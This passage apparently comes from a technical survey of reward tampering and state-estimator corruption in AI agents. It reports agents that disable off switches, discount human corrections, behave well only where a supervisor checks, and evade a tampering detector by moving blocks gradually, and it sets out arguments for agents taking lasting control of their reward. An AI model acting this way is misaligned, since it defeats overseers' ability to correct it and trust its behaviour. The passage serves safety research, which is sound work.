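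Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of feedback. Ordinary rewards satisfy them only if the designer can rule out corruption. Careful human evaluations can satisfy them if the robot receives the evaluations in a laboratory its designers have made safe. Stories that convey human values can also satisfy them if the robot can hear the stories in many places.

Learning from a person's behaviour is a borderline case, because an action mainly reveals what the person thinks of nearby states. In one example with two rooms, whenever the person is in the second room, the robot sees them choose to stay, but half the time they end up in the first room. The person may like the second room but often fail to stay there, or they may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time, while the robot misperceives every action in that room. Both explanations predict the same observations, so a robot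 that considers corruption unlikely will conclude that the person likes the second room, however long it watches.

### When the state is hidden too

A vote among places requires the robot to know which places it has visited. Suppose the shower also corrupts the robot's location reading. The robot could stand in the shower, believe it has walked through three rooms, and count three votes for the shower's reward. All the votes would then agree on the wrong reward, even though only one place is corrupt.

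Everitt and colleagues left open both this case and the case where the agent can influence the corruption, as it can with a delusion box. The later reward-tampering paper, described in previous sections, approaches the second case by analyzing what the agent would gain from corruption. The REALab experiments test decoupled feedback in a simulated world where the agent can interfere with that feedback. For hidden states, control theory already had a precise answer under restrictive assumptions.

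Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider industrial systems such as power grids and chemical plants. The state x is a list of n numbers that changes according to a known linear rule, and p sensors provide the readings y:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes what each sensor would read if nobody interfered. The vector e contains the attacker's changes to the readings, which are zero for unattacked sensors and can take any value for attacked ones. The attacker controls at most q sensors, and this set is unknown to the estimator but stays the same over time.

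By their main condition, an estimator can always recover the true state if and only if, for every pair of possible starting states, more than 2q sensors would at some point give different readings for the two states.

Suppose the attacker can corrupt two sensors (q = 2) and only four sensors distinguish state X from state Y. If the true state is X, the attacker can make sensors 1 and 2 show what they would show for Y. If the true state is Y, the attacker can make sensors 3 and 4 show what they would show for X. In both cases sensors 1 and 2 indicate Y and sensors 3 and 4 indicate X, so the data are identical and no estimator can determine the true state. If a fifth sensor also distinguished the states, at least three of the five would indicate the true one.

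The state can be recovered only if fewer than p/2 sensors are attacked, since at most p sensors can distinguish any two states. Five sensors tolerate at most two attacked sensors, and four tolerate only one. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of A and C reach this maximum after n steps, and that further readings never raise it.

"Almost all" has a mathematical sense here, and real machines can easily be exceptions because their sensors may not be redundant for the fact that matters. If the diamond robot has one camera and four thermometers, moving the diamond affects only the camera. Even with five sensors, the robot can't reliably track the diamond if an attacker corrupts the camera.

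The estimator chooses the state that explains the readings with the fewest attacked sensors. If five sensors give the diamond's position as 3, 3, 3, 7 and 7, it chooses 3, which requires two attacked sensors, over 7, which requires three. Finding this state is computationally intractable in general. A faster method minimizes the total size of the errors instead of the number of attacked sensors, but it may tolerate fewer attacks. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the theory to attackers who also falsify the commands sent to a machine's motors or valves, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery when they control a limited number of sensors and actuators.

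### When the attacker is the agent

A limit on the number of attacked sensors is plausible when the attacker is an outsider who has to break into each one separately. Fawzi and colleagues justify assuming a fixed set of attacked sensors by noting that taking over a sensor may take much longer than estimating the state. But the diamond robot can drive from one camera to the next. If covering three of five cameras would increase its reward, it would probably not stop at two.

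An agent that corrupts its own sensors has one advantage over the victim of an outside attack, because it may remember which sensors it corrupted. A robot that knows it has covered four of its five cameras can ignore them and rely on the fifth, since one uncorrupted sensor is enough when the corrupted ones are known. When they are unknown, a majority of the sensors must be uncorrupted.

But this knowledge protects only the robot's own beliefs. If a separate program computes the reward from a majority vote of the cameras, the robot can cover three, keep track of the real diamond with the other two, and collect the reward anyway. Cross-checking can therefore defeat an outsider and still leave the agent with a reason to tamper. The designer also has to remove that reason or put enough cameras out of the robot's reach.

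### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to remove the agent's reason to tamper with its sensor by restricting which actions it may choose. Their agent doesn't know what people want and uses the reward to learn it. It takes a single action a, which leads to a state s, and then observes a single reward r. A person or program judges the state's true utility u(s), but r may differ from that judgment if the agent has altered its sensor.

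The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(s|a) and B(r|s) are its predictions of what state an action will lead to and what reward it will then observe. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. This also determines C(r|s), the probability that the true utility of s is r, which is the total probability of all the utility functions that give s that value. The agent evaluates an action by

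V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) C(u|s,r) u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions.

Using reward as evidence does not by itself prevent tampering. Suppose the diamond robot can leave a rock outside the goal area, which is worth 0, or push it in. The robot thinks there is a 2/3 chance that people dislike rocks there, which would make pushing one in worth −1, and a 1/3 chance that people like them, which would make it worth 1. (The numbers come from a chess example in Everitt and Hutter's paper.) Pushing the rock in without tampering is worth −1/3 on average, so the robot should leave it alone. But if the robot pushes the rock in and also jams the reward sensor at 1, it will take the reading as proof that people like rocks, and the formula gives this plan a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a restriction, V(a) always equals the expected observed reward, so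 the agent has the same incentive to tamper as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

They therefore allow only *consistency-preserving* actions. An action qualifies if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

The agent must assign the same probability to seeing a given reward as to that reward being the true utility. The jammed sensor fails this test because the robot is certain to see a 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the true utility.

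Theorem 14 states that, for actions that pass, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

The formula no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent chooses states using its current beliefs about what people want and can't gain by biasing those beliefs. It can still learn from what it observes. For example, seeing milk in a fridge should change someone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but merely deciding to look shouldn't.

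The condition is attractive because the agent only has to compare two probabilities. Nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor's state inside an opaque network. In a small test with five situations, four sensor settings and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary agent always chose the sensor setting that showed the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only from consistency-preserving actions, and for most parameter values, these all kept the sensor accurate.

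The test can still pass a broken sensor. If the robot leaves the rock outside, the true utility is 0 whatever people want, so a sensor stuck at 0 gives the expected reading. A sensor that swaps 1 and −1 also passes if the rock stays outside. The paper lists this sensor as consistent with either action, but by the paper's own definition, pushing the rock in fails the test, because the swap makes a reading of 1 twice as likely as it should be.

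The theorem also depends on several conditions that a designer may find hard to meet:

- B and C must agree whenever the sensor is honest. The paper suggests calculating C from the agent's reward predictions in a few states that the designer knows to be honest. Two well-chosen states were enough in the small test.
- At least one action must pass. If every action carries even a tiny chance of breaking the sensor, the strict equality may exclude them all. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate version would work.
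- The sensor must stay honest unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. Otherwise, the agent could learn the wrong utility function from a fault or an outside attack.
- The proof covers one action and one reward. They leave longer sequences to later work.

The states that must be known to be honest resemble the safe places in Theorem 19. In both cases, the designer provides a link between the signal and the truth that the agent couldn't establish from the signal alone.

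### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what happens if the designer provides no such connection and the agent must work out for itself what its reward indicates. They conclude that an agent can never separate the reward signal from what the signal was meant to describe. If people send a high reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

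In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which reward is the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which reward is the number the camera reads. Both models fit equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

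The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. It receives a reward of 1, so the distal model's prediction of 0.4 is false. No experiment can falsify the proximal model in this way, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera. (The agent could also distinguish the camera from the wire behind it, but this would only move the target for tampering closer to its own computer.) After the test, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from ever interfering.

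Inferring from this experiment that an agent would take lasting control of its reward requires six assumptions. The table gives one way each might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | It does a narrow task well without needing such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when information is worth its cost | A designer builds it to avoid such tests; Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption |
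| It doesn't start out considering the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one | Its whole world is a chessboard, so a model that includes cameras and computers is needlessly complex |
| Testing the two models costs little | It cares only about the next few rewards, so even a short experiment is expensive |
| Lasting control of the reward is possible for an agent with enough available actions | Its actions are too limited to reach the source |
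| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | It isn't far enough ahead of the people who want to stop it |

Some of these failures correspond to possible remedies. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation of people, quantilising, risk aversion and learning from human behaviour, and raise concerns about each. MONA, the training method described earlier, is a form of myopia.

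One of the interviewers suggests that trainers could hold up the paper themselves and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the trainers would need some signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data perfectly. This would complicate the proximal model without refuting it. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such complications could lead an agent to dismiss the model from the start.

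Other critics doubt that advanced agents would pursue reward at all. Training reinforces whatever behaviour led to reward, so an agent might come to care about the task and never about the signal. Cohen's first assumption partly addresses this objection. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, must work out what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. This gives good reason to expect a capable agent to reason about where reward comes from. It is weaker evidence that the agent would choose the camera over the box, since a person who learns a new game from its score doesn't usually want to rewrite the scoreboard.

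The argument is also less general than "no observation can refute that" may suggest. The piece of paper in front of the camera refutes the claim that reward always *equals* the number on the box, but not the claim that people care about the box and that reward is evidence which the paper can block. An agent built like the one in value reinforcement learning could hold that second view and treat the 1 as a false reading. But its observations wouldn't support that view over the proximal one either, so it would hold the view only because its designer had built it in. The designer would also have to build in the purpose of the majority vote in Theorem 19, because an agent that had to discover that purpose for itself could conclude that its goal was to win the vote.

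A designer could also prevent the test by training the agent and then showing it no further rewards. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to the two models and can improve the world until the box shows 0.8. Honest work then earns 0.8 under either model. Covering the camera with a 1 and letting the number on the box fall to 0 earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent prefers honest work. But if it can do the honest work and also cover the camera, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. People would get the better world, but the agent would have a reason to keep them away from the camera.

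## Isolating the estimator and checking changes to it

A designer can try to put the state estimator out of the agent's reach, or inspect each change to the estimator before it takes effect. These protections don't depend on the agent's motives, but they have to work for an estimator that keeps learning from new data.

### What a barrier has to guarantee

An estimator that never changed could run from read-only memory. A learning estimator needs something that is allowed to write to it. Let Θ_t be the estimator's parameters at step t, h_t the history, and U the designer's training procedure:

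Θ_{t+1} = U(Θ_t, h_t)

Isolation must ensure that only U writes to Θ and that nothing alters U. It must also stop other machines from reading Θ or the belief state, because the no-incentive results assume this privacy.

The agent can influence even a perfectly isolated estimator, because its actions affect which observations the estimator learns from. Blocking this influence would also stop the estimator from learning from experience.

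Protecting an estimator mostly requires authentication, which attaches to the data a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that any later change can be detected. The training procedure would sign each new version of Θ, and the robot's computer would run only versions with a valid, current signature. The key must stay where none of the robot's actions can reach it. Encrypting the stored copy of the estimator would hide it from anyone without the key, but the processor would still need to be isolated because the estimator has to be in readable form while it runs.

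An append-only record accepts new entries but never lets anyone change or delete old ones. It would prevent Orseau and Ring's undetectable forgeries, which depend on the environment rewriting the whole memory. It also lets an outside checker recompute the robot's belief with a trusted copy of the estimator. If the record shows three "no diamond" readings from a stationary robot whose belief started at 0.5, the copy will compute a belief of about 0.001. If the robot's memory contains 0.99 instead, something has changed the belief or the estimator. For an estimator that learns, the checker must also repeat the training, which requires a record of the random numbers and the order of the data. The record stores whatever readings arrive, including false ones caused by a picture of a diamond on the lens.

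### Why barriers alone may not last

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working as agents become more capable. They point out that any realistic task needs a complicated mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it, and that the agent may be able to influence this mechanism. They don't prove this prediction or estimate how long any particular barrier would hold.

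As with the wrongly scored tricks described earlier, a robot that considers more plans is more likely to find one that gets past a barrier. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of its plans would get past the barrier and change its estimator. If the robot would gain from that change and considers 100,000 plans, it is almost certain to find such a plan, and it will choose it because it changes the estimator. If the robot would gain nothing, it has no reason to prefer such a plan, so the chance that its chosen plan breaches the barrier stays near 1 in 10,000 however many plans it considers.

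Small chances of damage still add up over a long working life, and an indifferent robot won't repair it. Barriers and backups are useful here because they only have to withstand accidents and outsiders, not a robot searching for a way around them. Barriers can also help make the no-incentive results apply, because an engineer would use isolation to try to keep the estimator private and the reward function fixed.

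### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen's magic box argument concerned an agent that takes control of its own reward. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), proposes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which combines a barrier with the removal of an incentive.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize reward within the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator asks to leave early, the program ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

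BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then it has received all the rewards it was trying to maximize. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from its actions through the outside world to those rewards. In an ordinary office, the operator could send a message during the episode, which would create such a path. The conclusion that BoMAI has no incentive to influence the outside world therefore depends on the room's physical isolation.

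In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but can't touch the hardware. If the pressure in either vacuum layer rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this.

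The room leaves one gap, because the rewards are stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI might hypothesize that its real reward is whatever a certain memory cell contains, and that it could persuade the operator to have someone change that cell after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, this hypothesis fits all past data as well as the intended one. The same ambiguity arises between the number on the magic box and the number the camera reads.

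The remedy is a prior that penalizes memory use. BoMAI plans with the most probable model of the world. A model that needs ℓ cells of working memory to simulate an episode gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Memory use between episodes isn't penalized, so a model in which only events in the room affect the episode's rewards can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. A model in which outside events also affect those rewards has to simulate the events before it can output the rewards, which should take more cells. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells divide a model's prior weight by ten billion.

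The safety theorem calls a model *benign* if an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. It states that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory within an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
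- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The second assumption is plausible but hard to test. Cohen and colleagues found that, among successful agents in ten simulated control tasks, those in larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. The width ranged from 8 units for a state described by three numbers to 1,600 units for one described by 24. This evidence is indirect because a network that chooses actions need not model its environment. Cohen and colleagues present it only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

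The third assumption matters most for state estimation. The theorem shows that BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside the room, but it assumes the estimator's integrity, which the sealed hardware and a formally verified operating system have to provide.

BoMAI has several limitations. No computer could run it, because its models include simulations of the entire world. It learns partly by letting a human mentor choose its actions for whole episodes, although it does this less and less often, and in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The safety guarantee also holds only in the limit, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the period before that. A severe memory penalty may lengthen this period, because BoMAI needs more data to overcome its initial preference for small models. The later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic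 Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusion and still describes the algorithm as impractical.

BoMAI is also limited to work that an operator can judge from inside the room. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. It might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out a threat only through the operator, who can leave and do nothing. The diamond robot could not work under these conditions unless the diamond and the goal area were also inside the room.

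### Checking an arbitrary modified agent

A designer might allow changes that pass a check instead of preventing all changes. The agent could do the checking itself, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do, but it would then resist corrections to a faulty utility function.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies the alternative of outside verification. A *corrigible* agent accepts shutdown and correction by people. Nayebi first proves that an agent that only maximizes the reward it receives can't be relied on to be corrigible. The proof takes a partially observed Markov decision process and adds a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄ more than twice the largest genuine reward. It then treats the agent's belief as the state. If each step of delay multiplies the value of reward by γ, tampering is worth r̄/(1 − γ)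 whatever the agent believes.

Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1, r̄ is 2.1 and γ is 0.9. Tampering now is worth 21. Earning one genuine reward first and then tampering is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 21 = 19.9, and never tampering is worth at most 10. Uncertainty about the world therefore does not prevent tampering. The agent changes its rewards but leaves its estimator alone, so its beliefs remain accurate. An agent that scored the future by its present reward function would gain nothing from tampering.

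Nayebi's remedy is to replace the single reward with five separate utilities. Four of them cover deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact, and each takes priority over the fifth, which covers the task. But an attacker who can rewrite the agent can rewrite these utilities too, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an agent after such an attack.

No program can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever take a forbidden action. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it in general. Suppose a checker could always identify which agents will take a forbidden action. For any program P, we could build an agent that runs P in the background, does nothing while P is running, and takes a forbidden action if P stops. Checking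 this agent would determine whether P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to updates to an estimator, because an update could run P and swap the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the estimator's model of the camera only if P stops.

The obstacle remains even with better oversight. Nayebi considers protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. If both the checker and the agents it checks can consult the protocol's results, the same kind of proof applies to those agents.

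The theorem rules out a checker that works for all agents, but a designer can still prove that a particular update is safe, and reject any update that comes without a proof. The theorem also does not strictly apply to a robot and simulator with finite memory, because they have finitely many states, although even 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 states, too many to check one by one.

Nayebi also considers the limited question of whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, H. For a deterministic agent in a deterministic simulator, one run of H steps gives the answer. For agents and environments that involve chance, Nayebi states that a randomized program can decide in a reasonable time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, and can do so without exposing private data such as the model's weights.

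The proof supports a weaker conclusion. Its test estimates the probability of a violation from many noisy runs and passes the agent if the estimate is below 1/4, so an agent with a 10% chance of a violation would normally pass. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. Even without the added noise, a checker needs about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. The test also depends on an accurate simulator, and it can't detect a change that takes effect after step H.

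### Edits that preserve the ability to learn

An update can pass a behavioural test and still leave the estimator unable to learn from later data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when a learner that edits itself keeps its ability to learn. Under the standard definition they use, a family of predictors is learnable if some finite number of examples is enough to find a nearly best member, whatever distribution the examples come from. Learnability depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

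Suppose an estimator classifies a camera signal as "diamond" or "no diamond" by the sign of a polynomial. A degree-9 polynomial can fit any labels on ten different signals, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the estimator will classify the eleventh correctly. If the agent keeps raising the degree whenever this improves the fit, each edit looks like progress, but no fixed number of examples will be enough to show that the estimator classifies new signals correctly.

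Their main theorem is that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the family of *all* predictors the agent could reach through its edits has a finite VC dimension. Checking each version separately is not enough, because each version could contain a single predictor, which gives it a VC dimension of 0, while all the versions together contain every possible predictor.

An agent that permanently reduces its memory to save resources could also lose the ability to learn things it could learn before. Wang and colleagues prove that some problems stop being learnable if the learner moves to a machine with a fixed, finite memory, even when the VC dimension is finite.

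One proposed rule accepts an edit to the estimator only if it passes two gates. The edit must keep the estimator within a family of limited VC dimension that the designer chose in advance. It must also reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds the difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. For example, if ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. The measurements before and after the edit could each be off by 0.02 and together exaggerate the improvement by 0.04, so the true error falls by at least 0.01. With high probability, every accepted edit is therefore a real improvement. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best predictor in the family has an error of 0.10, the rule can accept at most 20 such edits.

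These guarantees assume that the training and validation examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A robot violates this assumption when it chooses where to point its camera, and violates it more severely when it covers the lens. To apply the rule, engineers would need validation data that the robot did not help produce.

The rule also has to stay in force. Wang and colleagues write that "if the agent may optimize the guardian, then the guardian must also be guarded". They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring each change to the gates to pass a similar test, but do not claim to have solved the problem. Their rule does make isolation easier, because the gates don't have to keep learning as the estimator does. They can stay fixed and could run on a separate computer that the agent can't write to.

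Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, develop a similar rule for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. The rule accepts an edit only if tests show enough improvement on tasks the agent used to fail and little change on tasks it used to complete. They prove an upper limit on the probability of adopting an edit that makes the agent worse overall. The limits add up across rounds, so a designer who wants at most a 5% chance of a harmful adoption over 20 rounds could allow 0.25% per round.

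A cautious rule eventually blocks useful edits too. Cai and colleagues show that their rule can't approve further improvements once the agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where Z is the agent's failure rate, δ is the change the rule tolerates on previously successful tasks, and ε is the total measurement error. If these are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, the ceiling is 0.925. A second rule, which measures how much each edit harms previously successful tasks, can approve some improvements beyond this point. Both rules take the task score as correct, so they can't detect an edit that raises the score by falsifying the memory from which a program computes it.

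A good score may also hide that an agent has lost the ability to accept correction. In their position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call an agent *teachable* if it can still learn from human feedback after any edits it is allowed to make. They describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its update rule to give the corrections less weight. Its performance may keep improving while each correction changes the learner less. If the diamond robot did this, it could keep pushing diamonds as well as before, but engineers would struggle to teach it that a lump of glass is not a diamond.

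Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a batch of corrections changes the agent, and reserving some of the agent's capacity for future corrections. Their evidence is theoretical apart from a small synthetic study, but the measurement would be easy to add to a check on updates. Engineers could give the old and new estimators the same corrections and compare how much each one changes on related cases the corrections did not cover.

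### Screening what outsiders send

An isolated and carefully checked estimator can still produce false estimates if it relies on the wrong source. For agents that read websites, emails and databases, the usual threat is an outsider who controls part of what the agent receives. Defending against this requires a record of where each item came from, called its *provenance*.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. One restaurant has a rating of 3.9, but its owner writes a false platform rating of 4.9 into a field meant for descriptive tags. The agent takes 4.9 as the real rating and orders there. A safeguard that inspects only the agent's actions does not detect the problem, because the order makes sense given the false rating.

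In its belief update, the agent used the wrong observation function. The platform's rating is good evidence of what customers think, but an owner might type "4.9" into a tag whatever they think, so the tag should barely change the agent's belief. PIPES uses a language model to check each part of a response before the agent reads it. It flags text that doesn't belong in that part, such as a rating in a tag field, and text that contradicts a more trusted source.

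The researchers tested PIPES on six sets of tasks against an attacker that revised its text after each failure and could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PIPES reduced the attacker's average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3%. The agent scored 92.5% on ordinary tasks with PIPES and 90.6% without it.

PIPES checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, so it may still accept an owner's lie about the ingredients in a dish if no more trusted source contradicts it. Kariyappa and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the agent's instructions, tools or earlier history, so their threat model doesn't cover an agent that edits its own context.

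## Experiments with agents that can reach their own inputs, memory or scoring

The no-incentive results describe what an agent would gain from tampering if it optimized its objective perfectly. Experiments can show what trained agents do when they are able to tamper, but very few involve the state estimator. Most let an agent tamper with the feedback it learns from or with a stored number that determines its reward. Some recent experiments let language-model agents write their own memory. None lets an agent replace its state estimator and then checks whether scoring plans with the current estimator removes the gain from replacing it.

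### Planned and reinforced tampering

Suppose the diamond robot earns reward whenever its camera reads "diamond". If it has a model of the camera, it can predict that a picture over the lens will always produce that reading, and it may put one there at the first opportunity (*planned* tampering). A robot without such a model might knock a picture onto the lens by accident, receive a run of high rewards, and become more likely to repeat the movement (*reinforced* tampering). Reinforced tampering requires no understanding of cameras, only that the accident happens during training and that the extra reward reaches the training algorithm.

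Planning agents and model-free agents need different remedies. A planner that scores predicted futures with its current estimator has no incentive to deceive itself. This doesn't help with a model-free agent, because training reinforces whatever actions preceded a high reward. The designer has to protect the feedback instead. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly in systems capable enough to act on them, but they leave open whether acting on them requires advanced causal reasoning.

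One experiment, though it involved no tampering, suggests that an exploit can require very little reasoning. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a body in a dish, steered by a succession of tiny controllers that received no reward and could not plan. Controllers that kept the body near food lasted longer and left more mutated copies. In one world, the controllers evolved a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using its sensors, although a hand-built controller that used them did better.

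### Early tests

The first demonstrations let agents alter their own observations. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every percept shows a reward of about 10^16. In a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. If it steps into a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered, so the bucket works like a small delusion box.

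*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn when something, such as a supervisor's override or physical damage, changes the actions they have chosen. It compares Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa learns using a next action drawn from the agent's own unmodified policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs. The evolution strategy tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

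In their main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and the environment reverses its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor ends the episode with a reward of −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs gave the same result. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

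| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa never learn to take the supervisor into account, so they keep getting caught. The evolution strategy produces a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks, although no part of the algorithm plans to deceive.

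Two further tasks test the trade-off between accepting correction and avoiding self-damage. In one, the agent can disable an off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky, as the theory predicts for TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents respectively. Whether SARSA is TI-considering therefore depends on which "next action" the programmer puts into the update, which refines the 2019 reward-tampering paper's suggestion that SARSA is naturally TI-considering.

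In these tasks, the modifications affected only the agent's actions, not its beliefs. The results may still apply to damaged state estimators, since those would also change the agent's actions.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples and can physically interfere with its feedback. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too. The researchers measure tampering by comparing the number written to the blocks with the number the agent reads. They acknowledge that this can't distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the blocks in place.

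*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to compare several ways of training. Some agents learned from ordinary rewards. Others learned from *approval*, a score for how good an action is in the long run, and tried to maximize only the next score. The approval came from a network trained with secure access to the true rewards. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

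| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rewards, for reference | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

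The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agents trained on ordinary rewards made tampering their main activity, as the theory predicts for agents that optimize feedback they can corrupt.

The approval agents gathered apples until their route took them past a block, which they then picked up. They tampered when an opportunity arose but did not act to create one. This supports the earlier analysis of MONA, which removes the gain only from tampering that increases reward after the current step.

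*Decoupled* approval is meant to remove that remaining gain. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, asks for approval of the second, and learns only from that answer. Suppose the robot pushes the diamond half the time and moves a block the other half. Approval is 0.8 for pushing and 0 for moving the block, but moving the block adds 10 to the next feedback. With ordinary approval, the robot receives 0.8 after a push and 10 after moving the block. With decoupled approval, feedback averages 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 when the robot asks about pushing and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about moving the block. The corruption raises both scores equally, so the robot learns to push.

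Uesato and colleagues prove that this works, on average, if the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. It would fail if the agent could corrupt only the answers to questions about tampering. The method also assumes that an overseer can judge the long-term value of actions, but the overseer doesn't need to recognize tampering.

The tampering detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But once the detector's output became part of the reward, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cutoff. This failure is relevant to the checks described in the previous section.

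Uesato and colleagues averaged each result over only two training runs. More importantly for state estimation, the blocks held feedback rather than the agents' beliefs, so the agents could still see the room correctly while carrying the blocks around.

### Signals an agent can satisfy by itself

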